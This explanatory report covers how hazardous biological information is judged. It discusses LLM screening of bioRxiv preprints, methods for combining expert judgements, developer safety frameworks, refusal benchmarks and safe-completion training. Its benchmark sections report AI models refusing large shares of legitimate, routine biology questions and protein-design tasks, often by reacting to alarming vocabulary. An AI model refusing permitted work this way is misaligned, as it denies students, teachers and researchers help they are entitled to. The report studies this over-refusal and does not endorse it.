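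Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could do some of this work. They collected 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. A keyword filter searched the titles and abstracts for names of dangerous agents, technical terms and policy terms, and kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The researchers then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that was already about a year old. The rest of the 52,713 preprints went through only the keyword search.

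The model read each preprint's title and abstract three times and scored it from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC, and three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five to detect sensitive technical detail. A preprint was flagged if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, including 114 on at least one DURC criterion. Only 13 reached the threshold in all three groups of criteria.

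If the same share applied to the rest of the 2,361, the model would flag about 550 preprints, or 1% of the whole collection. That is more than 25 times the rate at Nature Publishing Group, but the gap does not show how many dangerous papers Nature's editors missed, because each preprint had 17 chances to be flagged and a high score could reflect a dangerous subject instead of enabling information. One flagged preprint, for example, investigated how bat coronaviruses spread to new hosts, which is a legitimate public health question. The model also was not given the methods sections, which would normally contain the details most useful to an attacker.

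The researchers did not check the flags against the judgement of human experts on any large scale, and acknowledge that the scores are not definitive judgements of risk. Their main accuracy test used 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 random preprints from a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Preprints in both groups scored close to zero. This shows that the models can recognise irrelevant papers, which is far easier than ranking the borderline papers that experts disagree about.

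Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score each preprint three times and measured how consistent the scores were, using Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any of the 17 criteria and reached 0.67 on only eight. Its two lowest values, 0.33 and 0.40, were for details about synthesis and weaponisation, which are among the criteria closest to enabling information. Several criteria have different names in the study's charts and its reliability table, so it is hard to tell exactly which judgements were stable.

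A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was given the same instructions as GPT-4.1 and gave the screened preprints an average score of 0.19 across all the criteria, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.16. A preprint server's choice of model could therefore change its flag rate as much as a change of policy would. Newer models may be more consistent, but consistency alone would not show that their scores were accurate.

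The approach is still promising as a first filter. About 550 flagged preprints over two years would be roughly five a week, few enough for a small group of specialists to read in full. If they also read a random sample of the preprints the software passed, they could estimate how many dangerous papers it missed, which neither the journals nor Sharma and colleagues have been able to do.

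## How can several expert judgements be combined into one?

Neither the 2026 US research policy nor the journals' 2003 statement includes a rule for combining several experts' judgements into one decision. The choice of rule can determine the outcome. In 2012, 12 of the 18 NSABB members who voted, or two-thirds, favoured publishing Fouchier's paper. The same votes would have blocked the paper if the board had required a three-quarters majority or given each member a veto.

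Some methods count experts' votes for or against release. Others combine numerical estimates, such as the probability that a text would help an attacker, and leave the decision to someone else. Both can improve on a single expert's judgement, but they are hard to test on hazardous information because people seldom find out which experts were right.

### Majority voting

The best-known argument for majority voting comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the proof's two assumptions. The first is that all voters have the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. The second is that voters are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the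 size of the group (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them (at least five) will be right about 90% of the time. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 27% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time do about as well as nine who are each right 70% of the time. Adding weaker members to a strong panel may therefore make it less accurate, even though a larger group can outvote more individual mistakes.

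Experts' judgements are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the assumption of independence as "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops panel members copying one another's votes, but people who trained in the same field and read the same evidence still tend to make the same mistakes. The NSABB's members all heard the same intelligence briefing in March 2012, so any error in it could have misled many of them at once.

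Suppose instead that one text in six is misleading, perhaps because it looks harmless to anyone with standard training. Each expert judges 20% of the misleading texts and 80% of the rest correctly, which still averages 70%. The majority verdict of nine such experts is then right 82% of the time instead of 90%. No panel of them, however large, could do better than about 83%, because most members would still get the misleading texts wrong. Adding an expert with different training could help more than adding several who think like the existing members.

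Condorcet's theorem cannot show whether a particular panel meets its assumptions. A hospital can compare its doctors' diagnoses with later test results, but nobody learns what readers would have done with a text the panel withheld, and years without an attack after a text is released prove little. The vote would look the same whether the experts were right 70% of the time or 40%. The theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer, and "Is this text hazardous?" may not have one until the panel has agreed on whose misuse it is worried about and how much help counts.

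### When any one person can release

A majority vote only works if the minority accepts the result, because often several people hold the same information and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes hypothetical scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

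Everyone in the example wants to do what is best for the world, but the most optimistic person decides for the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose optimism is mistaken. If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly approving a hazardous release, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if nine people each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a hazardous item, the chance that it is released is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. If release required a majority of the nine, the chance would be about one in 30,000.

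Like Condorcet's theorem, that last figure depends on the members making mistakes independently. If all nine always made the same mistakes, the item would get out 5% of the time under either rule. Shared training therefore reduces both the benefit of a majority vote and the danger that one member will act alone on an unusual opinion.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they cannot consult one another, each could ask whether a majority would approve. They could also set themselves a higher standard of proof. In one version of the model, a sole decision-maker should act if the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should act only if the estimate exceeds zero by about half the size of a typical error, and with four people, by about one typical error. Discussion can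 also help, but discussing hazardous information may spread the hazard.

Journal editors face this problem too, as the smallpox paper described earlier showed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the journals' 2003 screening agreement may have reduced the problem, even though the agreement had no legal force. However, each journal still made its own decisions.

One objection to deciding by vote is that people who defied their colleagues have sometimes done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. This is reasonable for government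 documents but much harder for a dangerous manuscript, because the outsiders would need to know what was in it.

### Vetoes and supermajorities

A veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone. If any of nine reviewers can block a text, and each independently objects to 5% of harmless texts, the panel will withhold 37% of those texts. Bostrom and colleagues compare such a veto to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support.

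A supermajority rule falls between a simple majority and a veto. The table illustrates this with nine independent experts who each correctly classify 70% of hazardous texts and 70% of harmless ones.

| Votes needed to release | Rule | Hazardous texts released | Harmless texts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Anyone can release | 96% | 0.002% |
| 5 of 9 | Simple majority | 10% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | Two-thirds | 2.5% | 27% |
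| 7 of 9 | Three-quarters | 0.4% | 54% |
| 9 of 9 | Anyone can veto | 0.002% | 96% |

Requiring six votes instead of five prevents three-quarters of the mistaken releases but nearly triples the harmless texts withheld. The supermajority mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, so it makes sense only if one kind is worse. Someone also has to decide whether release or withholding needs the extra votes. Under the NSABB's presumption in favour of open communication, withholding would more naturally need them, which would swap the percentages in the last two columns.

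These rules are hard to set when nobody learns the right answer. To choose between requiring six votes and seven, an organisation would need to know how often its experts mistakenly release information and how often they mistakenly refuse to. Without a record of those errors, it may adjust the rule in response to the last mistake that became public. Mistaken releases are more likely to become public than mistaken refusals, so the rule could become stricter over time even if the experts were already too cautious.

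### When one error costs more than the other

Simple decision theory gives a way to take unequal costs into account. Let p be the probability that a text is hazardous, H the loss from releasing a hazardous text and B the loss from withholding a harmless one. Releasing the text has an expected loss of pH, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Withholding is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)B.

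Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) > B, so the decision-maker should withhold when

p > B/(B + H).

If a mistaken release and a mistaken refusal are equally bad, it is right to withhold any text that is more than 50% likely to be hazardous. If a mistaken release would be 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%. An expert could then be almost certain that a text is harmless and still have good reason to vote against releasing it.

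The formula also shows why experts who agree about a text can vote differently. Suppose two experts both put the probability of hazard at 10%. The first thinks a mistaken release would be 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, which gives a threshold of 5%, and votes to withhold. The second thinks it would be four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 20%, and votes to release. More evidence about the text would not resolve their disagreement unless it moved the probability below 5% or above 20%, though someone who saw only the votes might ask for it.

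The best voting rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common hazardous texts are. Suppose a mistaken release is ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal, and half of the texts that reach the nine experts in the table are hazardous. Of the five rules, requiring six votes for release then gives the smallest total loss. If only one text in a hundred is hazardous, letting any one member release a text gives the smallest loss, because the stricter rules withhold so many harmless texts. This is a strong argument for screening texts first, so that a panel with strict rules sees only those that are fairly likely to be dangerous.

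Nobody can measure H or B with any precision, and the loss from a release could range from nothing to a pandemic. The formula is still useful because it separates two questions that a vote combines. Virologists and security specialists can estimate the probability, but comparing a small chance of mass death with a delayed vaccine requires a value judgement. An organisation could ask its experts only for the probability and have an accountable official set the threshold. It would then need a way to combine the experts' estimates.

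### Median ratings

One simple way is to take the median, the middle value when the estimates are in order. A single extreme opinion can shift an average a long way but usually has little effect on the median. In the earlier example of ten virologists, the average estimate of the danger was about 2% and the median was 0.1%. With a threshold of 1%, an organisation that used the median would go ahead, and one that used the average would not. Using the median reduces the influence of one badly mistaken expert, but it can also cause an organisation to miss a well-informed minority's warning.

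The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method is a widely used procedure in medicine for combining expert ratings. Panellists privately rate how suitable a treatment is for a particular kind of patient, from 1 to 9. They then meet, see the spread of ratings, discuss them with a moderator and rate again. The treatment counts as appropriate if the median is 7 or more and the panel does not disagree too much. Under the default definition in *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives*, a panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three members choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9.

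In a hypothetical case, nine experts might rate a hazardous text 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, where 9 means clearly safe to release. The median of 7 would normally favour release, but the three low ratings would make the result "uncertain". A simple majority vote would probably approve the text by six to three, without any sign that a third of the panel considered it dangerous.

Panellists can also discover at the meeting that they were rating different things. In a panel on heart treatment, doctors may disagree about patients with "mild angina" because they have two different classes of patient in mind, and the moderator can then split the item in two. A panel rating a hazardous text could also split an item if half the experts were imagining a novice reader and half a trained microbiologist.

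Even so, agreement does not show that the panel is right. Experts with the same blind spot will give similar ratings, so the check for disagreement will not detect their error. The method also leaves the most contested texts in the uncertain category, and someone else has to decide what happens to them.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve forecasts. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. They then see how their answers compare with the rest of the panel's and can revise their own. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), the rounds continue until the answers are stable, the experts agree, or the panel has completed a set number of rounds.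 Anonymity gives panel members an equal voice and limits the influence of dominant personalities.

There is reasonable evidence that the Delphi technique helps. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed the experimental research and found that Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, so the gain may come from using any structure.

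Delphi has a particular weakness when nobody can check the answers. Experts who see that they are outliers may move towards the group because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and the final numbers look the same in both cases. Delphi also does not guarantee convergence. The Delphi survey on bioweapons by Boddie and colleagues, described earlier, still found widely differing opinions.

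The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the range contains the true value. The group then discusses the answers with a facilitator, each expert privately makes a second estimate, and an analyst combines the results mathematically.

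Unlike many Delphi panels, the group does not try to reach a consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to identify emerging issues in biological engineering, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. The discussion was meant to let participants clear up ambiguous wording and share what they knew. The protocol suits hazard judgements well because a decision-maker can see how far apart the experts remain after hearing each other's reasons.

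Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups were somewhat overconfident at first. Their ranges should have contained the true value 80% of the time, but typically did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it.

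The study also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. An organisation therefore cannot assume that the most eminent people available will be the best judges for a hazard panel, although panellists still need to know enough to understand the text.

Predicting starfish numbers is very different from predicting misuse because researchers counted the starfish soon afterwards, and reef scientists see such counts regularly, so they get feedback that biosecurity experts lack. A more relevant test is whether experts can predict which published findings other scientists will be able to replicate, since whether a text is enabling depends partly on whether its method works for someone else. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the protocol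 helped experts make these predictions accurately. This evidence still doesn't cover who would try the method or what they would do with the result.

The protocol also takes time. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the exercise itself. A journal could use it for an exceptional manuscript, and an AI developer could use it when defining a category of dangerous outputs, but it would be far too slow for judging individual chatbot answers.

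### Weighting experts by performance

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works. The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the true answers, but the analyst does or will learn them. The experts then answer the questions that matter, which nobody can yet settle.

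For each question, an expert usually gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, if the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the low value about once, above the high value about once, and in each of the two intervals between them about nine times. The first score measures how consistent the expert's results are with this pattern. The second is higher for narrower ranges, because very wide ranges are seldom wrong but not useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

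The case for testing experts is strong. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the method. To test whether weighting experts by performance helps, researchers calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the analysis in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weighting did better in 42 of 49. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both papers, but the data are public and the results are too one-sided to be due to chance.

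Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers. This needs no test questions, so it may be more useful to a small organisation than performance weighting. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while both ways of combining the full distributions came close to 200.

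Critics doubt that a few test questions can identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument that ten questions are too few to show whether someone is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgements. It also cites several studies in which weighting experts equally worked about as well as weighting them by test performance, or only slightly worse.

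Test questions that resemble one another make the problem worse. If several depend on the same unusual event, an expert who misses that event gets them all wrong. In simulations for *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) found that the standard test could reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on the oil market and economic growth, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions about biological attacks would probably overlap in the same way, since there are so few attacks to ask about.

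The greatest difficulty in using performance weights for hazardous information is finding test questions that measure the right skill. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely observe the quantities they want to know, so the evidence for the method comes from how well experts do on further calibration questions. An analyst could ask biosecurity experts about laboratory accident rates or the results of past experiments. Experts who answer these well may be good at expressing uncertainty but still unable to tell whether a text would help a terrorist. If they can't, performance weights would make the panel look scientific without improving its judgements.

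### The discursive dilemma

All these methods become harder to apply when a decision depends on more than one question. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that a court's majority opinions could contradict one another even when each judge's own views were consistent. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates it with a contract case heard by three judges.

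The same thing can happen with a hazardous text. Suppose three experts agree that they should withhold a text only if two premises are true: the text is enabling, and its benefits do not outweigh the harm that an enabling text of this kind could do. Suppose they then vote as shown below.

| | Is the text enabling? | Do the benefits fail to outweigh the harm? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Withhold |
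| Expert B | Yes | No | Release |
| Expert C | No | Yes | Release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Release |

If the panel votes on the premises, it accepts each by two to one and must withhold the text. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it releases the text by two to one. No expert has made a logical mistake or changed their mind between the two votes.

No voting rule can remove the problem entirely. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List considered rules that accept any consistent set of individual opinions, always produce a complete and consistent group opinion, respect unanimous votes, and settle each question using only the votes on that question. They proved that, for linked questions like these, the only such rule is to adopt one particular person's opinions every time. Any other rule breaks at least one of the conditions. Voting on premises breaks the last, because the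 panel's decision on release no longer depends on how many members favour release.

Voting on premises has some advantages for hazard decisions. The panel can give reasons that support its decision, whereas a panel that voted on the conclusion would have to release the text even though each of the two reasons for withholding it had won a majority. An organisation can also ask different people about different premises, so that microbiologists judge whether a method would work and public health officials judge how useful it would be. The disadvantage is that the panel may withhold a text that two of its three members think should be released, and those members may reasonably feel that the procedure has overruled them.

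It is unclear which procedure would be right more often, and later events seldom show whether a judgement about a hazardous text was correct. An organisation should choose between the procedures before it sees any votes. Otherwise, whoever runs the meeting can pick the one that gives the result they want. In 2012 the NSABB voted on its recommendations and did not publish a separate count for each premise, so it is impossible to tell whether voting on the premises would have produced a different recommendation on Fouchier's paper.

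## How do AI developers decide which outputs are hazardous?

AI developers decide whether most outputs are hazardous before anyone asks for them. They write a policy, collect examples of what it allows and forbids, and train models and filters to follow it. Senior staff decide whether the result is safe enough to release, and employees later review some of the conversations that monitoring flags. Experts have the most influence early, when they help write the policy and the examples. If they disagree then and nobody notices, the model may apply one side's view to every user without anyone having chosen it.

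### Policies for models and policies for answers

Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all have safety frameworks that classify whole models by how much they could help someone cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A Tier 1 model offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model can meaningfully help novices with a basic relevant background create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention.

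Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets two similar thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, and the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Google DeepMind uses a "critical capability level" with an alert threshold below it.

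*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) summarises how the companies rated models from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic applied the protections for its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and added precautions anyway.

These ratings depend on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and for its higher threshold Anthropic assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Using a fixed year is sensible. If each company compared its new model with everything already online, including answers from last year's models, every model would seem to add little help, and none might ever reach the threshold.

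OpenAI also has a rule for uncertainty. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The company can therefore add safeguards before experts agree on what a model can do. But deciding that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't determine which answers the safeguards should block.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the content policy OpenAI uses to decide which outputs are hazardous. The company used to refuse any request that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. Its newer test, "meaningful facilitation", is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action. Instructions, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all count. The model may still give a general overview of a sensitive subject, unless the user has clearly expressed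 an intention to cause harm.

This is close to the distinction between enabling information and a dangerous subject, and it is better than judging a request by how much it resembles other bad requests. But it has the same weakness as the US research rules. Biologists can disagree about what "materially" means, just as reviewers disagree about "reasonably anticipated", so the policy needs examples.

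### BioTIER

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published BioTIER in July 2026. It contains 542 prompts in three risk sets, each with a recommendation about who should get an answer.

| Risk set | Prompts | What it covers | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A very narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Refuse everyone except vetted safety testers, and remove the material from training data |
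| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | Answer verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about dangerous subjects | Always answer |

Fifteen specialists with PhDs, in fields such as virology, microbiology and biosecurity, wrote every prompt by hand. Each prompt then went through three rounds of expert review and entered the set only if the reviewers reached a consensus. The team used AI models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists filled these with new prompts that went through the same review. Several AI companies helped pay for the work but, according to the paper, had no part in designing the categories or the prompts.

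The team tested 52 models, giving each model every prompt ten times. Three smaller AI models decided by majority vote whether an answer contained what the user had asked for. On the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also refused almost 24% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. Most models answered over 98% of them.

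Most of Claude's unnecessary refusals were of harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This suggests that Anthropic restricts dangerous subjects more broadly, while other companies focus more on the details that would enable harm. An expert who worries about idea hazards might defend Anthropic's choice, but it also leads to more refusals of legitimate questions from students and teachers.

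Only ten of the 398 restricted prompts drew a refusal from all 52 models in at least seven of ten attempts. Some developers have put little effort into biological safeguards, so this doesn't mean that they considered the other 388 and disagreed with SecureBio's experts. But even the four best-performing models shared a weakness on one theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety reasons and which accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts they answered.

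### What consensus does to contested prompts

Requiring consensus effectively gives every reviewer a veto over what enters the set. Suppose three reviewers judge each prompt independently and must all agree on its classification. If each has a 95% chance of agreeing about a clear case, about 86% of clear cases get in. If each has only a 60% chance of agreeing about a contested case, about 22% of contested cases get in, which makes them about a quarter as likely to be included as clear ones.

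The real loss could be larger or smaller. Reviewers who discuss a prompt may persuade one another, or the writer may reword it until the doubt disappears, which keeps the topic but replaces a hard case with an easier one. Marshall and colleagues don't report how many prompts failed to reach consensus or how often reviewers agreed at the start. They acknowledge that the classifications involve subjective judgement and that some edge cases may remain.

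Leaving disputed questions out of a test is reasonable, because it would be unfair to mark a model wrong on a question that divides virologists, and a set full of disputed answers would be a poor measure of the model. This becomes a problem if a developer treats the same set as a complete guide to which outputs are hazardous. A model could score 100% and still have no expert guidance on the questions that reviewers argued about. Its behaviour on those questions would depend on how it generalised from the clear cases.

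Developers could keep the rejected prompts in a separate file with each reviewer's classification and reasons. They couldn't use these prompts to calculate a score, but they could use them to find unclear parts of the policy. For example, if reviewers had disagreed because they had different readers in mind, developers would know that the policy needs to specify which reader to assume. The medical rating panels described earlier keep such cases by labelling them "uncertain".

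### Two benchmarks that classify differently

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompts by fixed rules, which avoids the need for consensus. It contains 47 groups of three prompts about protein design, and the prompts in each group differ only in the target protein. A prompt is "benign" if the target is a human protein with no biosecurity warning. It is "borderline" if the protein comes from an organism that requires level 3 containment or that the WHO lists as a priority pathogen. It is "dual-use" if the protein comes from an organism on a US list of dangerous agents, or if a database labels the protein a toxin.

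Like the old US list of 15 agents, these rules have the advantage that anyone who applies them will get the same answer. They also share the list's disadvantage, because they identify dangerous subjects rather than enabling information. Nine of the 47 groups involve requests for proteins that bind to a target. If the target is a toxin, such a protein might become an antidote, but the rules still place the request in the highest-risk tier.

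This affects how Weidener and colleagues rank the models. They subtract a model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts, so 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the model refuses both at the same rate. xAI's Grok 4.20 came first with 0.79. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.23, down from 0.67 for the previous version, because it refused 77% of the benign prompts instead of 33%. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals only lowered the score. The 77% rate is strong evidence of over-refusal, since the benign prompts concern ordinary human proteins. The score is less convincing as a measure of safety, because refusing legitimate work on dangerous agents also raises it.

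For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), fourteen experts wrote 61 legitimate, routine tasks based on journal articles and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard is not obvious from the wording. Colleagues checked the tasks before the team ran them on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent.

Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the safeguards were reacting to alarming vocabulary in both sets. More cautious systems refused more tasks of both kinds but were no better at telling them apart.

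| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test items | 542 | 141 | 107 |
| Basis of the classification | Consensus of experts | Official lists and database labels | Judgement of experts, checked by colleagues |
| Refusal rate, restricted, dual-use or hazardous items | 5.6% to 96.4% | 0% to 100% | 1% to 62% |
| Refusal rate, harmless or routine items | About 0% to 24% | 0% to 92% | 7% to 74% |

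The same model can have very different refusal rates on two of these tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of BioTIER's harmless prompts and 77% of RefusalBench's. Both results may be right, because BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's involve practical design work. A developer who looked only at BioTIER would think over-refusal was a moderate problem, but a protein engineer would consider it more serious.

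None of the three papers reports inter-rater agreement among human experts about what is hazardous. The agreement figures they report are for AI judges. BioTIER's three judges were unanimous on about 96% of the answers they graded, and RefusalBench's judges had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89. Both groups were deciding whether a model had refused, which is a much easier question than whether it should have. Their high agreement doesn't show whether a second group of specialists would put the prompts in the same categories.

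Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe. They argue that a refusal test in biology has no single correct answer, because the acceptable risk depends on who is using the model and what other protections exist. As a reference point, they note that journals had already published the methods in the routine tasks, so a model that refuses those tasks is applying a stricter standard than the journals did.

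### Safe completions

A model trained only to comply or refuse has no good response to a borderline question. OpenAI introduced an alternative, *safe-completion* training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training is based on evaluating the answer instead of the request, so the model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out operational detail.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model studies example answers whose reasoning refers to the written policy. Each example answers in full, gives restricted general guidance, or declines and suggests an alternative. In the second stage, the model produces its own answers and other models score them. One score, h, measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. The other, s, measures safety from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline and minor violations. The reward is

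r = h × s.

An invented example shows the effect. The model might have three possible answers to a borderline biology question.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation receives by far the highest reward, whereas a system that rewarded only correct refusals would have favoured the last answer. Minor violations also reduce the reward less than serious ones.

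The formula is limited in how it handles catastrophic risks because its lowest possible reward is zero, which an answer gets whether it is extremely dangerous or merely useless. Suppose the scorer has a probability p of giving the detailed answer a safety score of 0 and otherwise gives it 1. The answer's expected reward is then 1 − p, which exceeds the 0.6 for the general explanation whenever p is below 40%. But if a hazardous release is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, then by the earlier calculation the model should withhold anything with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. OpenAI can correct for this by giving doubtful answers very low safety scores or by adding separate filters.

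Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher on a 1-to-4 helpfulness scale.

They then compared GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful, and its mistakes were less serious. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The first comparison, though smaller, is a fairer test of the method.

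AI models graded both comparisons. OpenAI also asked people to rate pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour in general. Three to five reviewers rated each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and more often found GPT-5 more helpful. OpenAI had recruited them for their record on general professional tasks, not for expertise in biology. Their ratings are good evidence of what ordinary users would find reasonable, but a layperson may not recognise a sentence in a general explanation that would help a trained virologist.

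### Filters and human review

Safety training determines only some of what users see. Developers also run separate filters that can block a request before the model processes it, and Wintermute and colleagues found that these filters caused most refusals. The filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. A company could therefore train a model to handle borderline biology carefully, yet have a filter that blocks most of those requests first. Weidener and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% of which cited safety policy, and concluded that they more likely came from a filter with a few standard responses than from case-by-case reasoning.

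Letting the model reason about a task may help it identify hazardous ones. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether tasks were acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% when models were asked to carry them out. The gain is small, and it is uncertain because the filters blocked so many requests that few judgements were left to count.

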